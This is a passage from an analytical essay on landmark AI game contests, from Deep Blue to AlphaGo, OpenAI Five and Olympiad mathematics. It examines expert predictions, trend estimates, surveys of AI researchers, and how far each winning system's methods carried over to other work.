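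The match may still have helped Chinese officials to win support for a larger plan. Drafts or minutes from 2016 and 2017 could show whether it did, but the public evidence for the "Sputnik moment" is mostly the order of events and Lee's judgement. The reaction of Chinese engineers is better documented. On 31 March, Fortune (2016) carried a Reuters report that a team from China was planning to challenge AlphaGo.

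## What experts predicted and how far they changed their minds

Chess and Go experts often published predictions before a match, sometimes with a score, but hardly anyone recorded what the public expected. Most experts predicted that the human would win, and they tended to judge the machine by the last games they had seen it play.

### Four points out of six

Kasparov scored 2½ points out of six in the 1997 rematch. Most experts had expected him to score at least four, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, who don't name the experts or say how many there were. He had dominated the end of the 1996 match and had just scored 8½ out of 11 against the world's top players at Linares, in Spain. His rating had risen to 2820, his highest up to then.

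Kasparov had scored four out of six in 1996, so the experts who predicted the same score again were in effect assuming that Deep Blue had not gained on him. But IBM had said that the new machine was twice as fast. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes a rule that the Deep Blue team used when planning its hardware, that a tenfold increase in speed is worth about 200 Elo points, which makes a doubling worth about 60. A 4–2 score corresponds to a gap of about 120 points, so the extra speed alone would have halved Kasparov's advantage and made a score of around 3½–2½ in his favour the most likely result. This estimate leaves out everything Joel Benjamin had taught the team about chess. Six games are too few to test it, but anyone who had made it would have expected a close match.

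### Ten years away

Go players had more reason to think computers wouldn't beat them soon. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat humans at Go. A computer did so 19 years later.

By 2015 the usual estimate for Go was about ten years. Toby Manning, who refereed AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, gave that figure in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, published on 27 January 2016. Both he and Fan had expected Fan to win. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50% chance in AlphaGo's coming match with Lee Sedol. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had seen most experts wrongly predict the result of the 1997 match, favoured Lee Sedol. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy with little experience, and pointed out that Deep Blue's predecessors had begun beating grandmasters eight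 years before Kasparov lost. He thought AlphaGo might reach the top in a year or two, but it did so in less than two months.

Lee Sedol predicted on 22 February that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1 (Youkyung Lee, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*). He based this on the October games, in which he thought AlphaGo was still slightly weaker than he was, but those games were out of date by then. He was less sure that he would win a match held a year or two later.

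These opinions came from people journalists happened to ask. Miles Brundage, a researcher who makes and scores forecasts about AI, complained at the time that nobody had polled experts on Go properly. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) names some who had been less pessimistic. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, was among those who had said ten years, but Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on computer poker, had told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five at most. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in program strength and predicted that machines would overtake people in four years, which was off by one year.

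The ten-year estimates also assumed that Go programming would continue as before, with one or two people working on each program. According to Brundage, specialists in game AI had agreed at a meeting about a year earlier that Google or a similar company could speed up progress if it tried. Even experts who fully understood Go programs could have misjudged how much DeepMind would spend.

### StarCraft II

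By the time of AlphaStar, people knew that DeepMind was working on StarCraft. At the start of 2017, Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar beat TLO, a professional, 19 days before that deadline. Even DeepMind may not have expected the win much sooner. In early November 2018, someone at a Blizzard event asked DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals whether people could play against the program that day, and he said it was "still a bit early in the research".

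In January and February 2019, after DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins, Korzekwa asked his Facebook friends, his colleagues at AI Impacts and some members of an effective altruism group what they had expected. On average, AlphaStar had arrived less than a year sooner than they expected. This is weak evidence of good forecasting, because the respondents already knew the result, and Korzekwa suspected that some had begun to expect it sooner when DeepMind announced the project in 2016. Most also expected that within two years a program would beat the best humans without the disputed advantages. DeepMind's last published version, from October 2019, did not reach that level.

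In a larger survey in 2016, AI researchers were asked about a harder test, in which the program sees only video of the screen. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such a program would match the top players by 2021. Apparently none had by then, so experts can be too optimistic about games as well as too pessimistic. But DeepMind had moved on to other work, and a forecast of what is possible can turn out wrong because people stop working on the problem.

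One success at 50% says little about a forecaster, so Brundage scored a whole set of his predictions. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) he uses the Brier score, which averages the value of

(p − o)²

over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. Brundage scored 0.22. He did best where he could extend a trend in numbers, and worse where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts.

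### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

Many people concluded from the ten-year estimates that AlphaGo had arrived a decade early. Testing that conclusion requires a record of how fast Go programs had been improving. Early programs had no reliable ratings, so enthusiasts worked out their strength from games in which humans gave them handicap stones.

computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses the traditional rate of one amateur grade per stone. (Kyu grades run down from 30, for a beginner, to 1, and amateur dan grades then run up from 1.) At the end of 1997, for example, three trainee professionals from Taiwan, rated at about 6-dan, each gave the leading program 11 stones. One won and two lost, which puts the program at about 6-kyu. The data are rough, since rating systems differ between countries and the programs ran on anything from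 laptops to AlphaGo's cluster.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) drew on several records of Go programs' performance and found that they improved by around one stone a year, but unevenly. In one series of prize matches, the handicap that programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and at another time it did not change for three years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating the best players.

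AI Impacts has a way of measuring how far a new result departs from a trend, in years:

jump = gain ÷ previous yearly rate − years since the last record

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examines 38 trends in technology for sudden jumps, measured in years ahead of the trend. It calls a jump of ten years moderate and one of a hundred years large. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. For example, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these shares are higher than they would be for technology in general.

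*Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, finds no jump equal to even ten years of progress in chess between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years and came partly from new hardware. However, these ratings cover programs tested on standard computers, so they exclude Deep Blue, which used custom chips.

The study does not include Go, although a list of AI Impacts' research projects, quoted in *Discontinuous Progress*, described it as a particularly important case to check. DeepMind's handicap games allow a rough estimate of the jump. The single-machine AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four stones and won 77% of the games. computer-go.info values that handicap at three and a half stones, and a 77% winning rate is worth about one more, so AlphaGo was about four and a half stones ahead. The distributed version was another stone stronger. At one stone a year, five and a half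 stones is five and a half years of progress, or a jump of about five years after subtracting the time since the previous record. The version that beat Lee was even stronger, perhaps by a stone or two, but the jump would still be below ten years.

The size of the jump depends on the assumed yearly rate of progress. Brundage says that progress had slowed in the years before AlphaGo, and if it had fallen to half a stone a year, the same gain would count as a jump of about ten years. But rival programs had also just begun to use neural networks. Facebook's darkforest had improved by two or three grades within months, so AlphaGo's lead was shrinking when DeepMind announced the program.

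### Algorithms, hardware and money

A jump in strength may come from a better method or a bigger budget. Brundage argued that people should adjust AlphaGo's result for hardware, data and effort before calling it a breakthrough.

- The largest version DeepMind tested used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and darkforest was the only one he knew to use GPUs, with 64 of them and 8 CPUs in its largest version. With 48 CPUs and a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen.
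- DeepMind had a large collection of human games to train on. Brundage did not know how this compared with what other programs had used.
- Fifteen to twenty people worked on AlphaGo, several of them experts in computer Go.

Hardware alone accounted for the difference between the weakest version of AlphaGo, which played at amateur level, and the strongest, which played at professional level. Brundage extrapolated this trend from two seconds of thinking time per move to about five minutes, roughly what the Seoul match would allow, and the projection reached Lee's level. Ten days before the first game, he wrote that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. He warned that extra hardware might not keep producing the same gains at that level, but his crude projection was more accurate than most experts' predictions.

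His hardware argument is less convincing as a reason to play down the method. AlphaGo's policy network beat Pachi without any search, which an older program could not have done on any hardware. Crazy Stone did not use GPUs, so giving it 280 would not have helped. Much of what DeepMind had invented was a way to use extra processors to play better Go. Similarly, according to computer-go.info, faster processors hardly helped Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until a new search method let them use the extra power.

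Thompson and colleagues tried to separate the effects of hardware and methods statistically, using 104 results from Go programs. Differences in computing power explained 49% of the variation in strength, compared with 88% in chess. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points on the European Go Federation's scale, or around two and a half stones, since an amateur grade is about 100 points. Yet when DeepMind gave the same program 22 times as many GPUs, it gained about one stone. Returns probably diminish near the top, but the comparison across programs is also biased because newer programs tend to have both faster hardware and better methods, and the calculation attributes some of the methods' effect to the hardware.

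Spending on computing was growing quickly throughout the field. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computing used in the largest training runs was increasing about tenfold a year, mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. AlphaGo therefore looks like several years of ordinary progress achieved early by spending more on computing, with a new method that made the spending worthwhile.

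### Three surveys of AI researchers

A forecast about Go is narrow. If the matches changed how soon experts expected human-level AI, it might show in the surveys that Katja Grace and colleagues have run since 2016, the third of which is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked, in another version of the question, when every occupation would be fully automatable. The table gives the dates by which the combined answers reached a 50% chance.

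| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between the first two surveys, programs beat Ke Jie at Go, four specialists at poker, two professionals at StarCraft II and the world champions at Dota 2. Experts' predicted date for AI to do every task moved one year earlier, while their predicted date for it to do every occupation moved about 25 years later. There was no famous match before the next survey, little more than a year later, but the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier.

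The surveys can't establish whether matches or the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed experts' minds. The first survey took place in May and June 2016, after Lee's defeat, so its answers already reflected any effect AlphaGo had on researchers. Dozens of other results came out between one survey and the next, including GPT-4 in March 2023, and nobody asked respondents which results had changed their minds. Individuals may also have changed their predictions a lot without changing the combined figure, because shifts toward earlier and later dates can cancel out.

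The pool of respondents changed too, from two publication venues to six in the 2023 survey, and at most about a fifth of those invited replied to any of the surveys. Small differences in wording also had a large effect. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, yet the 2023 forecasts for tasks and for jobs were 69 years apart. Given that gap, a change of 13 years is hard to interpret, and a change of one year means almost nothing.

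### What forecasters look at now

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes its reasons each time it changes its dates, which makes it much easier to see how particular evidence affected them. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its estimates for the automation of coding more than a year earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main evidence was a measure by the research organisation METR of the length of programming tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two kinds of evidence, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers, but the dates hardly changed.

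Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts a great deal in November, as *Q3.5 Timelines Update* describes. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7). Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. All of them now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

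They reach these dates by several methods, such as extending the trend in how well AI judges which experiments to run, or in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. None of them uses the result of a contest. A match usually shows only whether the machine won on one occasion, whereas forecasters can extend the trend in a series of measurements on the same scale, as Yamashita did for Go. The new measures also concern AI research itself, so forecasters don't have to guess how skill at a board game carries over to it.

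They are harder to check, though. Anyone with a copy of StarCraft II could replay AlphaStar's games and count its actions, but few outsiders can see how quickly Anthropic's research is going. METR's range is wide, and Lifland and colleagues warn that programmers may exaggerate how much AI helps them. Lifland's group also had only preliminary explanations for why its own model had just failed badly.

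Contests are still good for settling forecasts, because they have a date, a result and human opponents. In 2017, Brundage wrote down a probability for StarCraft, and two years later it was clear that a professional had lost. Elon Musk's challenge to T1 would settle forecasts about Grok 5 in the same way, as long as the two sides agree beforehand on what input the model gets and how fast it may click.

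## What the winning systems could do outside the match

Spectators of the famous matches had to guess what else the winning systems could do, but enough time has passed to check those guesses. Deep Blue's technology was of little use outside chess, whereas OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly with the method it had used for its Dota 2 bots.

### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, argues in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) that people tend to overestimate what machines can do because they judge them as they would judge a person. Someone who labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy can also point to the baby, and would know where to hold a bottle to feed it. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the label but could not do either of these things. Brooks calls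 the label performance and the wider set of abilities competence. Similarly, chess programs could beat every human but could not explain why a move was good.

In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks later turned this into a general rule and applied it to language models, writing that they cannot reason at all. That claim is very hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs they produced in 2026. His rule is a good warning against hasty inference, but it can't be used to measure how capable any particular system is.

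Firestone uses the same two words a little differently, with competence meaning what a system knows and performance meaning what it does with that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet in experiments they stare longer at an object that seems to float. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Firestone lists Watson's "Toronto" answer among the odd errors that machines make, and argues that such errors don't always reveal a missing ability. Conversely, two systems can perform equally well for different reasons. A match can therefore understate or overstate a system's abilities, and what people later managed to do with the system is better evidence.

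### Deep Blue: a general computer with chess chips

Deep Blue combined an RS/6000 SP, a computer that IBM sold commercially, with parts that could only play chess. Bartholomew, Greengard and colleagues reported after the match that similar machines were in use at more than 2,800 sites, and that IBM had not developed the SP to beat Kasparov.

The chess parts were 480 custom chips, which could recognise about 8,000 features of a position. According to IBM's technical paper, the team created and tuned most of these features by hand. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips*, estimates that a general-purpose computer needs up to 40,000 instructions to process one position, while each chip processed at least two million positions a second. The chips supplied most of the computing power that beat Kasparov, but they could not do work outside chess, such as weather forecasting.

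IBM's history of the project credits Deep Blue with influencing financial modelling, data mining and drug development. Experience with such a large parallel machine probably helped, but SP computers were already doing scientific and commercial work in 1997. In a tenth-anniversary press release, IBM (2007) called its Blue Gene supercomputer Deep Blue's descendant. That is reasonable as a description of the parallel design, but it has nothing to do with chess. According to CIOL's *IBM Deep Blue shifted to museum*, Deep Blue spent four years on database research before IBM gave one of its two towers to the Smithsonian.

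Hsu's plans are a better guide to what the chess technology was good for. They began with his chess card for ordinary PCs. He thought the team might next use its skills to master shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but he expected Go to remain out of reach for some time.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued in *AI as Sport* (1997), a review published a month after the match, that the pursuit of tournament wins had harmed the field scientifically. He compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if geneticists had spent decades breeding fruit flies for racing. Early programs had tried to select promising moves, as people do, and to recognise when a bad move in one position would also be bad in a similar one. Programmers dropped both ideas because examining every move on faster hardware won more games. Programs also did not learn to divide a board into regions and analyse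 them separately. McCarthy pointed out that people would play almost as well on a board four times as wide, but the programs would no longer be able to search deeply.

### Watson: one name for several systems

*Jeopardy!* looked much closer to useful work, since people in many jobs need answers to questions asked in ordinary language. The Texas Tribune (2013) presented a project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston as the next problem for Watson, the quiz champion. The hospital and IBM were building the Oncology Expert Advisor, a program to help doctors choose treatments by interpreting patient records and medical literature. They had begun with leukaemia in 2012, according to Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*.

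The project cost $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). CIO, a technology magazine, puts IBM's share at almost $40 million and the consultancy PwC's at over $21 million, nearly all of it without board approval. IBM stopped supporting the pilot on 1 September 2016. An audit passage quoted in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* confirms that doctors were not using the system that month and that no other hospital had tried it.

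The auditors examined contracts and management, not Watson's scientific merit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. Critics often treat the project's failure as proof that Watson could not do medicine, while IBM called the pilot a success. The evidence shows that a hospital and two large companies failed to turn the pilot into something doctors used, a serious failure that could have happened even with a good program.

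More published evidence exists about Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In 2018, doctors in Bengaluru, working with IBM staff, reported that its recommendations agreed with those of their own specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. A Korean hospital found agreement in only 49% of 656 colon cancer cases. Neither figure measures whether patients did better. The program may have added little in the cases where it agreed with the doctors, and the studies could not establish who was right in the rest.

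In *Jeopardy!*, every clue has an accepted answer, and nearly all the answers are titles of Wikipedia articles. IBM could therefore train the quiz system on thousands of old clues and check whether each response was right. Cancer specialists have no comparable set of accepted answers, and treatment also depends on local practice and on details scattered through a patient's records.

IBM soon used Watson as a brand for products that had little in common with the quiz system. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that Watson was analysing radiology images, although the system that played Jennings and Rutter could not process images. IBM had donated one of the quiz system's 90 servers to a museum in 2014, according to the Computer History Museum (2014).

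In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. Much of that business, including its medical databases and imaging software, came from companies IBM bought years after the match. The sale therefore reflects badly on IBM's health strategy but is weak evidence about the machine that won in 2011.

### AlphaGo: the method and the company

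The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had learned from human games and received some hand-designed information about each position. In October 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. A neural network still guided its search, but DeepMind now trained the network to predict the search's choices and the result of each game, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

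AlphaZero applied the same procedure to chess and shogi. In a thousand games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that had mastered Go still couldn't play chess. In an editorial in *Science*, Kasparov welcomed AlphaZero as evidence that chess could still serve as "a laboratory of cognition", a role close to the one McCarthy had wanted for it.

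AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is harder to attribute to AlphaGo. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and Hassabis has said he turned to the project after the Seoul match. David Silver, who led AlphaGo, also co-wrote the main AlphaFold paper. But AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and it did not play against itself or search through moves. AlphaGo contributed people, confidence and probably a larger budget, but DeepMind might have built AlphaFold without playing Go.

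AlphaProof is much more clearly a descendant of AlphaGo. DeepMind combined a language model with AlphaZero's training method to search for proofs in Lean. Each step of a proof is like a move, and Lean checks whether the proof is complete, as the rules of Go determine who has won. But Google's gold-medal entry of 2025 was a version of Gemini that wrote in ordinary language, so even in mathematics AlphaGo's method was only one of the methods that worked.

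### OpenAI Five: the training method

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which it had published in July 2017, a month before the match against Dendi. The program acts, sees how things turn out, and makes actions that went better than expected more likely. For each action, training tries to increase the smaller of two numbers,

r × A and r′ × A

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, A is how much better the outcome was than expected, and r′ is r restricted to a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. The restriction removes the incentive to change behaviour drastically because of one lucky result.

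In 2018, OpenAI used the same algorithm and much of the same code to train a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. OpenAI trained it in simulation, randomly varying friction, weights and sizes so that the skill would transfer to the real world. A year later the hand could solve a Rubik's Cube, though a standard algorithm computed which faces to turn. The hand succeeded 60% of the time on moderate scrambles and 20% on the hardest. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021.

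PPO mattered far more for language models. OpenAI had people compare pairs of answers from a language model and trained a second model to predict which they would prefer. PPO then made highly scored answers more likely, with the second model's score replacing winning at Dota as the goal. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year.

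OpenAI Five deserves only part of the credit. Researchers at OpenAI had expected games as long as Dota 2 to require fundamentally new methods, and the project showed them how far an existing method, PPO, could go with enough computing power. But PPO did not originate with the project, and the language models had already learned most of what they knew from text.

### From Olympiad medals to open problems

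In October 2025, three months after the two gold-medal scores, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions turned out to be in the literature already, which supported doubts that Olympiad skill would lead to research.

It was out of date within a year. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's internal models. For nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates that a solution cost an average of about $110 in computing, though the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, cost about $2.7 million.

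OpenAI made the largest single release, of 372 results, on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that 63% of the results were full solutions. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. This rate is low by Olympiad standards, but mathematicians had failed to solve these problems. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14.

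Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. Applying a technique to unfamiliar problems is the kind of wider competence that Brooks warned people not to assume. But Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expected some once people understood the ideas.

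Binder describes the models' mathematical skill as largely a side effect of training for coding and other valuable work. The Olympiad did not cause this progress, but the medals were an early sign of how good general models were becoming.

### Which contests pointed to something wider

| Contest | Generality of the winning method | Closeness to useful work | Game-specific engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
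| Deep Blue | Low | Low | Very high |
| Watson | Medium | High | High |
| AlphaGo | High | Low | Moderate, then nearly none |
| OpenAI Five | High | Low | High |
| Olympiad, 2025 | High | Fairly high | Low |

A game's resemblance to useful work is the weakest explanation for how widely the winning system's method spread. *Jeopardy!* resembled the work IBM wanted to sell and Go resembles almost no job, yet AlphaGo's method found wider use. Brooks makes a more helpful distinction between closed worlds, such as chess, and open ones, such as roads, where unexpected things keep happening. AlphaZero's method moved easily from Go to chess to formal proofs because a computer can check success in all three. Watson's move from *Jeopardy!* to hospitals was harder because hospitals have no answer key to check its responses against.

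Game-specific engineering explains well why little of Deep Blue carried over to other tasks, but it doesn't explain the case of OpenAI Five. OpenAI's programmers scripted the order in which heroes bought items and designed detailed rewards for progress during a game, yet the system's training algorithm, PPO, still worked elsewhere. A system's usefulness outside the match seems to depend on how much is left when the parts built for the game are removed. Without its chess chips and chess knowledge, Deep Blue was a computer that IBM already sold, whereas a version of AlphaGo trained without human games played better than the original.

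Generality is the best of the three explanations, provided that the system won because of its general part. Deep Blue also used a general technique, searching ahead, but it needed the chips and the grandmasters' knowledge to beat Kasparov. Some systems are also more general than others. DeepMind and OpenAI had to train a new network for each new task, while the Olympiad entries came from models that could already write code and answer questions on almost any subject.

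Five famous contests are a small sample, and it is easier to rate a method's generality after seeing where it led. But some of the evidence was available at the time. McCarthy's review came out within a month of Kasparov's defeat, and PPO had controlled simulated robots before OpenAI Five played anyone. AlphaGo was harder to judge, because outsiders learned only 19 months after the Seoul match that it didn't need human games.
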